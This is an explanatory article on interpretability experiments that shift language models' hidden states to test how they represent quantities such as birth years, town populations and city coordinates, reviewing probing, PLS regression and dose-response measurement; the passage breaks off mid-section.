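# How Language Model Outputs Change When Internal Representations of Quantities Are Shifted

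## Background: shifting a hidden state and measuring the response

Language models answer questions about quantities such as a person's year of birth, the population of a town or the number of words in a sentence. A model computes its answer through many layers of arithmetic on long vectors, and researchers can often recover the quantity from those vectors with fairly simple statistics. Recovering the quantity doesn't show that the model relies on it. To test this, researchers change a vector by a measured amount partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run on the changed vector, and record how far the answer moves, much as in a dose-response study. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used this method on Meta's Llama 2 in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. As they shifted the model's vectors for the philosopher Karl Popper further along one direction,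 the birth year in its answer changed from the correct 1902 to 1929, then 1957, then 1968.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 a hidden state consists of 5,120 numbers, and there are 40 layers. Each layer adds to the state twice. An attention module adds information that it collects from the token itself and those before it, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a nonlinear calculation on that one token's vector. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as, in essence,

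h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer such as "7.5 billion" takes several rounds.

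Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 12 is still in the sum at layer 13. The vector also changes what later layers compute, and this change need not be proportional to the vector's size, because attention and the MLPs are nonlinear. Doubling the vector may therefore not double the shift in the model's answer, so experimenters have to measure the relationship.

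### What a probe can establish

A probe is a simple model that predicts a quantity from hidden states, usually a linear regression of the form ŷ = w·h + b. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and works through Llama 2, saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, and chose the weights W that minimise

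‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is a hidden state and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights, a precaution against a probe with thousands of weights memorising its training examples. On names outside the training set, the states of the 70-billion-parameter model gave an R² (the share of the variance that the predictions account for) of 0.911 for places around the world and 0.835 for the death years of historical figures.

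A successful probe does not show that the model uses an internal map or calendar. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe how a probe could succeed without one. Suppose a model had no representation of latitude but did mark, with a separate direction for each country, which country a place is in. A probe could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude and put every city at the centre of its country. The latitudes would then come from the probe rather than the model. A property can also be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the difficulty to a disconnect between the probe and the original model, since a probe can score well whether or not the property plays any part in the model's predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can also pick up accidental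 correlations because hidden states have so many dimensions. Training a second probe on random labels helps to catch these correlations, but it does not address leftover information.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. A probe for spatial information succeeds in both, but changing the hidden state along a single direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon and −7.3 points in BAGEL. The BAGEL result was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and widening the intervention to 16 directions produced no spatially selective effect either.

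### Four ways to intervene

An intervention changes a hidden state during a run and leaves the rest of the model to compute from the changed state. In its simplest form the experimenter adds a multiple of a fixed vector:

h' = h + αu

Here u is the direction along which the quantity appears to increase, and α sets how far and which way the state moves along it. Experimenters take u from the weights of a probe, from the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of prompts, or from a related regression. They also choose where to add it. Heinzerling and Inui changed five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the entity's name, because later layers can partly undo a change made in one place. Additions at successive layers accumulate, so α understates the total shift in such designs.

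Pinning a neuron means holding one unit of an MLP at a chosen value regardless of its input. Gurnee and Tegmark pinned a neuron in the smallest Llama 2 at a range of values. The neuron's activation correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Pinning is close to adding a direction to the hidden state, because a neuron writes into the state along a fixed output vector. Changing its activation from a to a* adds (a* − a) times that vector. The size of this shift varies from token to token because it depends on a, the activation the neuron would have had without pinning.

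The experimenter can also use a probe to determine the change. They choose a value for the probe to return, compute the gradient of the probe's error with respect to the hidden state, and take small steps in the opposite direction, which reduces the error fastest, until the probe returns that value. With a linear probe, the gradient always lies along w, so the procedure reduces to h + αw. With a nonlinear probe, the gradient's direction can change as the state moves, so the path can bend. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses "causal probing" for the wider family of methods that use a probe to alter or remove a property and then measure the model's predictions. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues used linear and nonlinear probes, among other tools, to look for spatial representations in two older models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They found that intervening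 on these representations affected next-word prediction.

Activation patching, which replaces a hidden state, doesn't need a direction. The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, copies a hidden state from that run, and puts it in the corresponding place in the first run. If the first prompt concerns a 30-year-old and the copied state comes from a prompt about a 60-year-old, an answer near 60 is evidence that the state carries age or something correlated with age. An advantage of this method is that the model itself produced the copied state, though in a different context. However, the state also brings whatever else it encodes about the second prompt. A narrower version copies only the state's component along the probe's direction.

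### Step length and target value

The dose is the size of an intervention. It can be a step length or a target value, and the horizontal axis of a response curve shows whichever is used.

The step length is the distance the state moves, which is α times the length of u. Every example gets the same shift. The units are arbitrary, so experimenters usually rescale them. Heinzerling and Inui, for example, set the ends of their range to −1 and 1.

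With a target value, the experimenter names the value that a fitted readout should return after the edit and works out the step that achieves it. For a linear probe, solving w·(h + αw) + b = y* gives

α = (y* − ŷ) / ‖w‖²

If the probe's estimate of a person's birth year is 1902, the target is 1950 and ‖w‖² is 4, then α is 12. If the estimate is 1940, the same target needs an α of only 2.5. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, use this minimal edit on a compressed version of the model's vectors. When the readout is a curve fitted through naturally occurring states, the target is a point on that curve. The experimenter can then move the state along the curve or along a straight line between two states.

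Specifying a shift as a target value lets researchers predict the size of the response. If later layers read the quantity on the same scale as the probe, raising the target by ten years should raise the answer by ten years. Researchers who specify a step length instead must calibrate it before they can make such a prediction.

### Four outputs to record

The most likely answer is what a user would usually see, and it is the crudest measure. In an invented example, a model gives 1900 a probability of 0.70 and 1910 a probability of 0.30. A push that changes the split to 0.55 and 0.45 leaves the most likely answer at 1900, but a slightly larger push, to 0.45 and 0.55, changes it to 1910. The expected value, which is the sum of the candidates weighted by their probabilities, moves from 1903 to 1904.5 and then to 1905.5. The same run can therefore look abrupt when measured by the most likely answer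 and gradual when measured by the expected value. However, the expected value may be a number the model would hardly ever give.

Recording the probability of each candidate keeps the most information, but the curve for a single candidate is easy to misread. Suppose that only a linear map and the softmax follow the edit. Each logit then changes at a constant rate m as α grows, and the token's probability p changes at the rate p(m − m̄), where m̄ is the average of these rates weighted by the current probabilities. Because m̄ rises with α, most tokens gain probability up to a peak and then lose it. Only the tokens with the highest rate keep gaining. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved such a pattern for a simplified model and checked it on eleven language models. In a birth-year experiment, the probability of 1929 may well fall at large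 α simply because the logit for 1957 rises faster.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, suits arithmetic and comparison tasks. It drops both when an edit shifts the quantity and when the edit merely damages the model, so on its own it is weak evidence about direction. Experimenters can also apply any of these measures to a second quantity, such as the year of death when the edit targets the year of birth. An unintended change in the second quantity is a side effect.

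### Order and proportion

Many studies summarise a response curve with Spearman's rank correlation. The calculation replaces the doses by their ranks and the answers by theirs, and correlates the two lists. What it discards is easiest to see with made-up numbers:

| Dose | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1900 | 1900 | 1902 |
| −1 | 1910 | 1901 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1920 | 1902 | 1902 |
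| 1 | 1930 | 1903 | 1950 |
| 2 | 1940 | 1990 | 1950 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Slope of fitted line (years per unit) | 10.0 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| R² of fitted line | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

All three curves are monotonic, since none reverses. Curve A is also proportional, meaning that equal changes in dose give equal changes in the answer. Curve B has the same perfect rank correlation as A, although it rises by a year at a time and then jumps by 87. Curve C is stepped, with two flat stretches and a jump, and its rank correlation is still 0.87. A curve that stops changing for good while the dose keeps rising is saturating. Real data can also have flat stretches and a high correlation. Heinzerling and Inui report a correlation of 0.98 for one series of Popper answers in which the same year recurs over several consecutive doses.

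A fitted slope also gives the size of the effect, here in years per unit of dose. It needs to be read alongside the R² or the plot, because a slope can fail to match any part of its curve, as the slope of 18.2 does for curve B. The scale matters too. If evenly spaced doses produce populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the response is proportional to the dose on a logarithmic scale but far from proportional on a linear one.

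Researchers can also test predictions about a slope's sign. Zhou and colleagues studied verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". They extracted vectors from sentences containing each of 22 verbs, added them to the hidden states of new sentences, and measured the probability of the "to" version as a share of the two versions' combined probability. The slope of this share against the verb's original bias was positive. It turned negative when they edited every bias b to 1 − b, and became essentially flat when they gave all the verbs the same extreme bias. This is good evidence that the graded value matters, not just the presence of the vector.

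In the same study, Zhou and colleagues also found an error signal in the vectors, which measures how unexpected a sentence's structure is given its verb. Editing this signal shifted the output in an orderly way, but the unedited vectors did not produce the behaviour such a signal should cause. An orderly response to an edit therefore shows that later layers can react to a direction, but not quite that they ordinarily do.

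### Random directions and the natural range

Adding any sufficiently large vector to a hidden state will change a model's output, so the experimenter needs a random-direction control, which measures the effect of adding random vectors of the same length. Srivastav (2026) used this control in *Steering the Language Axis*, a study of language rather than quantities. Srivastav found a direction separating English from Chinese hidden states in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model, and added it at layer 18 while the model was answering English prompts. The proportion of Chinese characters in the output rose from zero to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for random vectors of equal length. Random vectors are a fair comparison because, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to any given direction (the cosine is typically about 0.02). In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, however, random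 vectors did cause some drift between languages, so the control has to be rerun for each model and layer.

For quantities, the comparison with a random vector should cover the whole curve, because a random push may well change a birth year but should not raise it steadily as the push gets larger. A random vector is also a rather lenient control, since it points mostly into dimensions where natural hidden states may hardly vary. Barez and colleagues list tougher baselines to run alongside it, including the principal components, which are the directions in which hidden states vary most.

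Later layers learned to process the hidden states that text produces, and a large enough α creates states that no text would produce. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested doses from 1 to 20 on personality traits. Expression of the trait typically rose, peaked at low to moderate doses and then declined, while the coherence of the text fell sharply. A plateau or reversal at large α may therefore reflect a model that is breaking down, and reveal little about how it uses the quantity. Testing too narrow a range, however, can make a saturating curve look proportional.

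To choose realistic shift sizes, researchers can project ordinary hidden states onto u and see what range they cover. Heinzerling and Inui used the training examples in this way to set their smallest and largest shifts, then divided the range into 80 steps. Srivastav measures α in multiples of the average gap between the two languages. The comparison with random vectors used α = 5, which probably moves the state well beyond anything text produces. The fluent samples mostly come from α = 2 or 3. Even a range matched to the data can overshoot in individual cases, because the shift is added to the state's existing position. A shift that moves the state for an average person to the latest birth years in the data will move the state for someone born in 1990 past them.

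## Birth years, populations and other facts about named entities

Heinzerling and Inui's study covers facts that a model has memorised about well-known people and places, such as when someone was born or how many people live in a town. They tested four models that are now well behind the frontier: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The answers mostly moved in the expected order as the shift increased, but in the two examples printed in full, they moved in very uneven steps.

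### Finding the directions

The first step was to find a direction for each property. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, without using the property's values, so its leading components may be unrelated to the property. Suppose that hidden states had only two coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and marks whether the text is about sport or politics. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and tracks birth year, at 30 years per unit. PCA's leading component would be the first coordinate, which doesn't help predict birth year. In a real model with thousands of coordinates, dozens of such unrelated components can come before the useful one.

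Partial least squares regression (PLS) uses the quantity during the search. It looks for the unit vector w whose projection Xw has the largest covariance with the quantity y. For centred data the solution, as Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, give it, is

w ∝ Xᵀy

The first direction found by partial least squares (PLS) is a sum of the entities' hidden states, each weighted by how far that entity's value is above or below the average. In the example with two coordinates, the covariance with birth year is 0 for the first coordinate and 30 for the second, so the first PLS direction lies entirely along the second.

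PLS finds further components by repeating the search on whatever the earlier ones left unexplained. *On optimal linear prediction* (2024) sets out the algorithm. Let e₀ be the centred hidden state and f₀ the centred quantity. Round j computes a weight vector and a score,

w_j = cov(e_(j−1), f_(j−1)),  t_j = w_j · e_(j−1)

and then subtracts from both the part that the score predicts:

e_j = e_(j−1) − p_j t_j,  f_j = f_(j−1) − q_j t_j

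Here p_j and q_j are ordinary regression coefficients on the score. After k rounds the prediction is the average of y plus q₁t₁ + … + q_k t_k.

In the 13B model, seven components predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91, and four were enough to reach 95% of that. Elevation was the least predictable of the six properties, with a best R² of 0.43. Across all models and properties, the best fits needed 2 to 17 components, whereas Heinzerling and Inui say PCA, as Gurnee and Tegmark used it, needed 50 to 100. Neither method could predict anything after they shuffled the answers among the entities or replaced the hidden states with random vectors.

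The number of PLS components need not equal the number of dimensions in which the model stores a birth year, although Heinzerling and Inui write of two- to six-dimensional subspaces. Every component score is a linear function of the hidden state, so the whole prediction reduces to ŷ = ȳ + β·(x − x̄), which uses a single direction β. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki point out that PLS can need several components to recover one such direction simply because the predictors are correlated. In their intervention, Heinzerling and Inui moved hidden states along individual components, not along β, and they suspect that edits along one dimension were too simple for a property that occupies several. An edit along β would also be one-dimensional, but it would combine all the components in the regression.

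### What "monotonic representation" means

Heinzerling and Inui define the term in two steps. A property is represented linearly if, for all pairs of entities i and j with different values, the difference between their hidden states is a positive multiple of some vector u:

x_i − x_j = αu, with α > 0

It is represented monotonically if the multiples also follow the order of the values. That is, for any three entities with values q_h > q_i > q_j, if x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u, then α_hj > α_ij.

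Taken literally, this definition is far too strict for whole hidden states, because all people would have to lie on one line in order of birth, and nothing in their states could distinguish a philosopher from a footballer. It is more sensible if x is only the part of the state that encodes the property. Even then, it fixes only the order of people along u, so those born in 1900, 1910 and 1990 could be equally spaced.

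Heinzerling and Inui test a related claim. They add larger and larger multiples of u to one entity's hidden state and check whether the model's answers come out in order. If they do, later layers respond to u in an orderly way. The series of altered states satisfies the definition by construction, so the experiment doesn't show where the states of real people lie relative to one another. The evidence for that is the regression fit and some plots of the first two components. The scoring is also more lenient than the definition, because a Spearman correlation can be high despite a few reversals, any one of which would break a strict ordering.

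### The intervention, step by step

For each of six properties, Heinzerling and Inui drew 1,000 well-known entities from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. They put each name into a question, such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?", and saved the hidden state of the name's last token at 30% of the model's depth (about layer 12 of 40 in the 13B model). They trained the regression to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, because they wanted to explain what the model outputs.

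For each component, Heinzerling and Inui used 80 doses spanning the range of the training states along that component. They tested the doses on 100 entities that they had not used to fit the regression. They added each dose in five consecutive layers centred on the same depth, at the last token of the entity's name, up to two tokens before it and one token after it. They appended "One word answer only" to the question, recorded the quantity in the answer, and calculated the Spearman correlation ρ between dose and answer.

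The training data that set the dose range include some odd cases, such as the death year of Spock, the Star Trek character, who dies in 2263. Heinzerling and Inui chose which layers and tokens to edit through a quick search that used only birth years in the 7B model, and they kept the same choice for every property and every model. They acknowledge that a fuller search would probably find better places to edit. If longitude responds weakly, they may have edited in the wrong place.

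### Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui print the 13B model's answers for Popper at 21 doses along each of the first six birth-year components. Four of the components, at about half of the doses, give a good idea of the variety:

| Dose | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 | Component 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 | 1906 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 | 1906 |
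| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 | 1906 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1957 | 1902 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1955 | 1968 | 1929 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 | 1929 |
| ρ | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Component 5 is the source of the sequence 1929, 1957, 1968 that Heinzerling and Inui use as their main example. Its answers never reverse, and its ρ of 0.98 is the highest of the six, but the response is far from proportional. The full positive dose adds 110 years, while the full negative dose removes 22. Nearly all of that decrease happens at the first negative step, where a dose of −0.1 already gives 1882. A dose ten times larger removes only two more years. On the positive side, the answer keeps rising in jumps. The last jump, between doses of 0.7 and 0.8, takes it from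 1968 to 2012, which is after Popper's death in 1994. A straight line fitted to the 21 answers has a slope of 74 years per unit of dose and an R² of 0.85. That slope is too shallow for the positive half and more than three times too steep for the negative half.

Some of the imbalance could come from the scaling, if −1 and 1 stand for shifts of different lengths. But it isn't limited to Popper. The plot of average changes in birth year for the 13B model has an axis running from about 0 to 150 years, so negative doses seem to have had little effect on most people's birth years. The corresponding axis for Falcon 7B runs from −150 to 100, so the lean towards later years seems specific to particular models or directions rather than common to birth years in general.

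A high ρ does not guarantee that the answer changes consistently with the dose. Component 1 has a ρ of 0.91, but as the dose becomes more negative, the answer falls to 1619, stays there from −0.4 to −0.7, jumps 269 years in the wrong direction to 1888, and then falls to 1815. Component 2 has a ρ of 0.87 although no negative dose has any effect. Component 6 raises the year slightly whether the dose is positive or negative, and its low ρ of 0.39 does indicate a problem.

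The first component covaries most with birth year but does not control the answer best. This can happen because PLS ranks directions by how hidden states and answers vary together across people, without accounting for what later layers do with those directions. Component 1 may well mix birth year with other things that differ between historical periods.

### The population of Zittau

In the second example, the experimenters asked the model for the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, while moving the hidden state along the first population component. Without the edit, the model answered 40,000.

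| Dose | Answer | Change | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to −0.7 | 12,000 | −28,000 | 4.08 |
| −0.6 to −0.4 | 20,000 | −20,000 | 4.30 |
| −0.3 to −0.2 | 25,000 | −15,000 | 4.40 |
| −0.1 to 0 | 40,000 | 0 | 4.60 |
| 0.1 | 10 million | about +10 million | 7.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.3 billion | about +1.3 billion | 9.11 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 7.5 billion | about +7.5 billion | 9.88 |

The series never reverses, and its ρ is 0.98. On a linear scale, it is nearly flat for the whole negative half and then rises steeply. The full positive dose changes the answer by about 270,000 times as much as the full negative dose. A logarithmic scale seems more natural for populations, and on it the negative half has fairly even steps, each dividing the population by between 1.25 and 1.7. A straight line now accounts for 84% of the variance in the 21 answers, up from 69% on the linear scale. The two halves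 still don't match, because the full negative dose divides the population by about 3, while the full positive dose multiplies it by nearly 190,000. The first positive step alone multiplies it by 250, which is almost half of the total upward movement on the logarithmic scale.

Independent evidence suggests that models encode the size of numbers logarithmically. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes on Mistral 7B to predict the logarithm of a number written in the text. The probes reached an R² above 0.998 on a test set that mixed decimal and scientific notation. A model has to recall a town's population rather than read it in the prompt, so this result only makes the logarithmic scale a reasonable choice. PLS can't show which scale the hidden states follow. In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues compared PLS with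 PCA on written numbers and found that PCA showed more compression of large values. They argue that PLS distorts the spacing between states because it fits them to the target values.

Heinzerling and Inui offer two tentative explanations for the jumps but test neither. The first is that some numbers are probably very frequent in the training data, such as 1.3 billion, once the population of China, and 7.5 billion, once that of the world. The model may keep giving one of these numbers until the shift is large enough to produce the next. The second is tokenization. An answer such as "10 million" takes several tokens, and switching between digits and a word like "million" can change the size of the number enormously. The jump from 40,000 to 10 million coincides with such a switch. Something similar could explain why Popper's birth year jumps from 1968 to 2012, since Llama 2 writes numbers one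 digit at a time and must change the first digit to leave the 1900s.

The regression may also have contributed. PLS weights each hidden state by how far its value is from the average, and Heinzerling and Inui don't mention taking logarithms of the populations before fitting. The colour scale on their population plots ends at about 4.9 billion, and the next label down is 867,305. If they fitted raw populations, a few countries and continents would dominate the sum Xᵀy. The "population" direction would then point from ordinary places towards the largest ones, and a step along it might well change a town's representation into a country's. Refitting on logarithms would be an easy way to check this.

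### Average effects by property

Averages over 100 entities show how typical these examples are. The two regression columns are for the 13B model, and ρ is the average correlation between the dose and the answer about the targeted property. Heinzerling and Inui added the last three properties only for the intervention.

| Property | Best R² | Components for 95% of best R² | ρ, 13B | ρ, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
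| Birth year | 0.91 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Population | 0.79 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Start of working life | – | – | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Year of founding | – | – | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Area | – | – | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A curve with a single jump can have a ρ of about 0.87, as the made-up curve C did earlier, so an average of 0.84 for birth year is compatible with answers that jump only once or twice. A plot of the average curve over many people would smooth out such jumps.

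Heinzerling and Inui interpret the low correlations for longitude and population as a sign that the model encodes these properties less well. The regression results suggest otherwise, because PLS predicted both properties far better than it predicted elevation. Yet elevation responded to editing almost perfectly in order, so a probe's accuracy on a property is evidently a poor guide to how well editing controls it, at least among these six properties. Heinzerling and Inui also mention a simpler reason to expect a low correlation for longitude in a footnote. Longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so it has no consistent order from low to high.

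The sizes of the changes vary much more than the correlations do. The axis of the elevation plot reaches 6,000 metres for the 13B model but only 80 metres for Falcon 7B. The longitude axis for the 13B model reaches 14,000 degrees, although no two longitudes can differ by more than 360, so some of the edited answers were evidently not longitudes.

### Side effects

Heinzerling and Inui then asked the model about one property while editing another. For example, they added the birth-year direction while asking when someone died, or the population direction while asking when someone was born. With nine properties, there are 72 such combinations. They report an average ρ of 0.65 for targeted properties and 0.53 for side effects in the 7B model, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. They suggest that the 7B model has a shared scale from small to large, which it converts into years, metres or people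 depending on the question, and that the 13B model combines such a scale with directions specific to each property.

The stated average of 0.85 doesn't match the paper's grid of results. The nine correlations for targeted properties in the 13B model average 0.74, and only two of them exceed 0.85. The text gives the same low values for longitude and population as the grid, and a conference poster by Heinzerling and Inui repeats the grid, so these values are not misprints. The average side effect from the grid is 0.57, close to the stated 0.58, and both averages for the 7B model match the text to within 0.01. With the corrected figure, the gap between effects and side effects is 0.16 in the 13B model and 0.13 in the 7B model, compared with 0.27 and 0.12 using the stated averages. This removes most of the contrast between the two models, which was the main evidence for property-specific directions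 in the larger one.

Some side effects are expected because the properties are related in the real world. Someone born fifty years later will normally die later, so a model that kept its facts consistent should change both dates. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, found rank correlations in Wikidata of 0.96 between birth year and death year, 0.98 between birth year and the start of working life, and 0.57 between the area and population of places. On this account, side effects are sensible inferences by the model and don't require a shared scale.

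Real relationships between quantities may add to the side effects, but a rough test using the 13B model's grid suggests that most of the side effect is there without them. People have no area, yet adding the area direction shifted the birth years the model gave with a ρ of 0.73, slightly higher than for the death-year direction (0.68). Side effects average 0.70 among the three dates in a person's life, and 0.56 between those dates and the five measurements of places (area, elevation, latitude, longitude and population). The second average is 0.55 in the 7B model. Area and population are correlated in reality, but editing area and asking about population gives the smallest side effect in the 13B grid (0.34).

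This favours the shared scale, but the correlations could also be accidental. Heinzerling and Inui used random vectors as a control for the regression but report no such control for the intervention. A shift in a random direction can easily make an answer change once and then stay the same, which produces a sizeable correlation for that entity. If the averages use signed correlations, these accidental correlations should largely cancel over 100 entities, but they would not cancel if each figure came from the best of several components. The paper doesn't specify which component the averages refer to, and for Popper ρ ranges from 0.39 to 0.98 depending on the component.

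In the 13B model, six of the nine properties respond most strongly to their own direction. A seventh, year of founding, responds as strongly to the population direction as to its own. Only area and longitude respond more to other directions. Random pushes would not easily explain this pattern, so the directions are at least partly specific, even if the averages make them look nearly interchangeable.

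The correlations also don't show how large the side effects are. Heinzerling and Inui raise the related question of whether, if there is a shared scale, a shift worth 100 years would change an answer about elevation by 100 metres or by an amount comparably large for elevations, such as 1,000 metres. Answering this would require slopes in each property's units.

### Later models

Takagi and colleagues returned to the overlap between properties in newer models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 32B). They trained PLS on one property and used it to predict another, without intervening. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and true values averaged 0.82 within a property and 0.25 between properties. This gap is much wider than the one in the editing experiments, but the two are hardly comparable because the correlation here is calculated across many entities, while the editing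 measure is calculated for a single entity over a series of doses.

The overlap was greatest among dates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a regression trained on when people started working predicted their birth years better than one trained on birth years did. Takagi and colleagues used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities agree after the influence of a third is removed. The direction for the start of working life had a partial correlation above 0.4 with birth year, but below 0.2 with the start of working life. The birth-year direction was much more specific to its own property, with a partial correlation above 0.3 with birth year and below 0.2 with the start of working life. They infer that these models encode birth year more strongly, and that the start of working life is entangled with it. Editing along the "start of working life" direction may therefore mostly change birth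 year. That would fit the result from the older 13B model, where this edit moved birth years with a ρ of 0.77.

The researchers did not find a single subspace that represents all numeric properties alike, but a second experiment suggests that unrelated numbers can still interfere with each other. They placed worked examples before a question, such as the areas of four other towns before a question about Sapporo. Answers drifted towards the average of the numbers in the examples, more so with more examples and in smaller models. The PLS reading of the hidden state at the final question mark also drifted, but in the larger models this internal drift carried over less to the answer. A shift along the direction that a probe finds therefore need not produce a matching shift in the output, even when ordinary text causes the shift.

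Population remains harder to read than birth year in at least one newer model. AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted PLS to Llama 3.1 8B and obtained a rank correlation of 0.84 for birth years and 0.63 for populations. The usual order reversed in the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, where the correlations were 0.03 for birth years and 0.62 for populations.

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) add the random-direction control that the original study lacks. They shifted hidden states along the first PLS component in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B while asking the models to compare two people or places. In Llama 3 8B, shifts along this component changed more answers about birth and death years than shifts in a random direction did, but the difference was smaller for latitude. This is good evidence that the directions for dates affect answers in newer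 models too. Because the answers were only yes or no, the experiment can't show whether a larger shift moves a birth year further.

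## Coordinates of cities and positions of objects

Heinzerling and Inui's edits changed latitude fairly reliably but longitude only weakly. Locations are harder to study than dates, because a model that represented only each city's country could answer many geographical questions, and a probe could still produce a decent map from its hidden states. An experiment on locations therefore has to show whether the model represents coordinates or only countries. This is difficult in most of the experiments below, because the output they record is a country name or a word such as "left".

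### Six datasets and one kind of probe

Gurnee and Tegmark collected three sets of place names and three sets of dated items, and fitted the same kind of ridge regression probe to each. The figures below are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last three columns are for a second test, in which they withheld a whole block of names, such as every place in one country, from the probe's training data.

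| Dataset | Names | R² | Block withheld | Error, block included | Error, block withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (death year) | 37,539 | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
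| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error is the share of entities whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position does. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5.

A nonlinear probe raised the R² for world places only from 0.911 to 0.926, so a linear probe captures nearly all the location information that the nonlinear one does. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. The model evidently computes a place's approximate location whenever it processes the name, even without being asked.

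### Does the probe supply the map?

The rival explanation is that the model stores only which country each place is in, and the probe supplies the countries' locations. Such a probe can fit very well. If the centres of countries have a standard deviation of 25 degrees of latitude, and places scatter around their country's centre with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, the R² would be 625/(625 + 64), or 0.91. A high R² for world places is therefore no evidence against this explanation.

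Withholding whole countries from the probe's training data is a better test. If every country had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, a probe trained without Portugal would give the Portuguese direction a weight of zero and place every Portuguese location at the average location of the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probe instead placed withheld countries on the correct side of that average, though at the wrong distance from it. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far below 0.5. This rules out the strictest version of the explanation, in which country directions are unrelated.

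A model that stored no coordinates could still mark features such as continents, language families and climates, and a probe trained on Spain and France would then place Portugal in roughly the right part of Europe. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results, and call the evidence weak. The results are least encouraging at the finest scale, where the error for withheld boroughs of New York was 0.433, not much better than chance.

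They also set single neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model to zero and found the words in Wikipedia that became hardest to predict. For one neuron that tracks location, seven of the ten worst cases were codes for types of tropical climate. For another, five of the ten were the word "Europe". These neurons clearly affect the output, but the results don't show that the model uses coordinates, because "Europe" is a region and a model could learn which places are tropical without knowing their latitudes.

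Some behaviour also suggests that models rely on regions. Toronto lies south of Portland, Oregon, but a model relying on regions might place it to the north, because most of Canada lies north of the United States. *GPSBench* (2026) includes a small set of questions about directions between cities, some of which invite this kind of mistake. Performance on the set rose from 70% to 100% when the prompt included both cities' coordinates. A model that reliably used its own internal coordinates should have gained less.

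### Following a probe's gradient

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's output depends on the location that a probe finds. Their models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion), were already small in 2023. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities in 100 countries. For some of the probes, they measured the error as distance over the Earth's surface:

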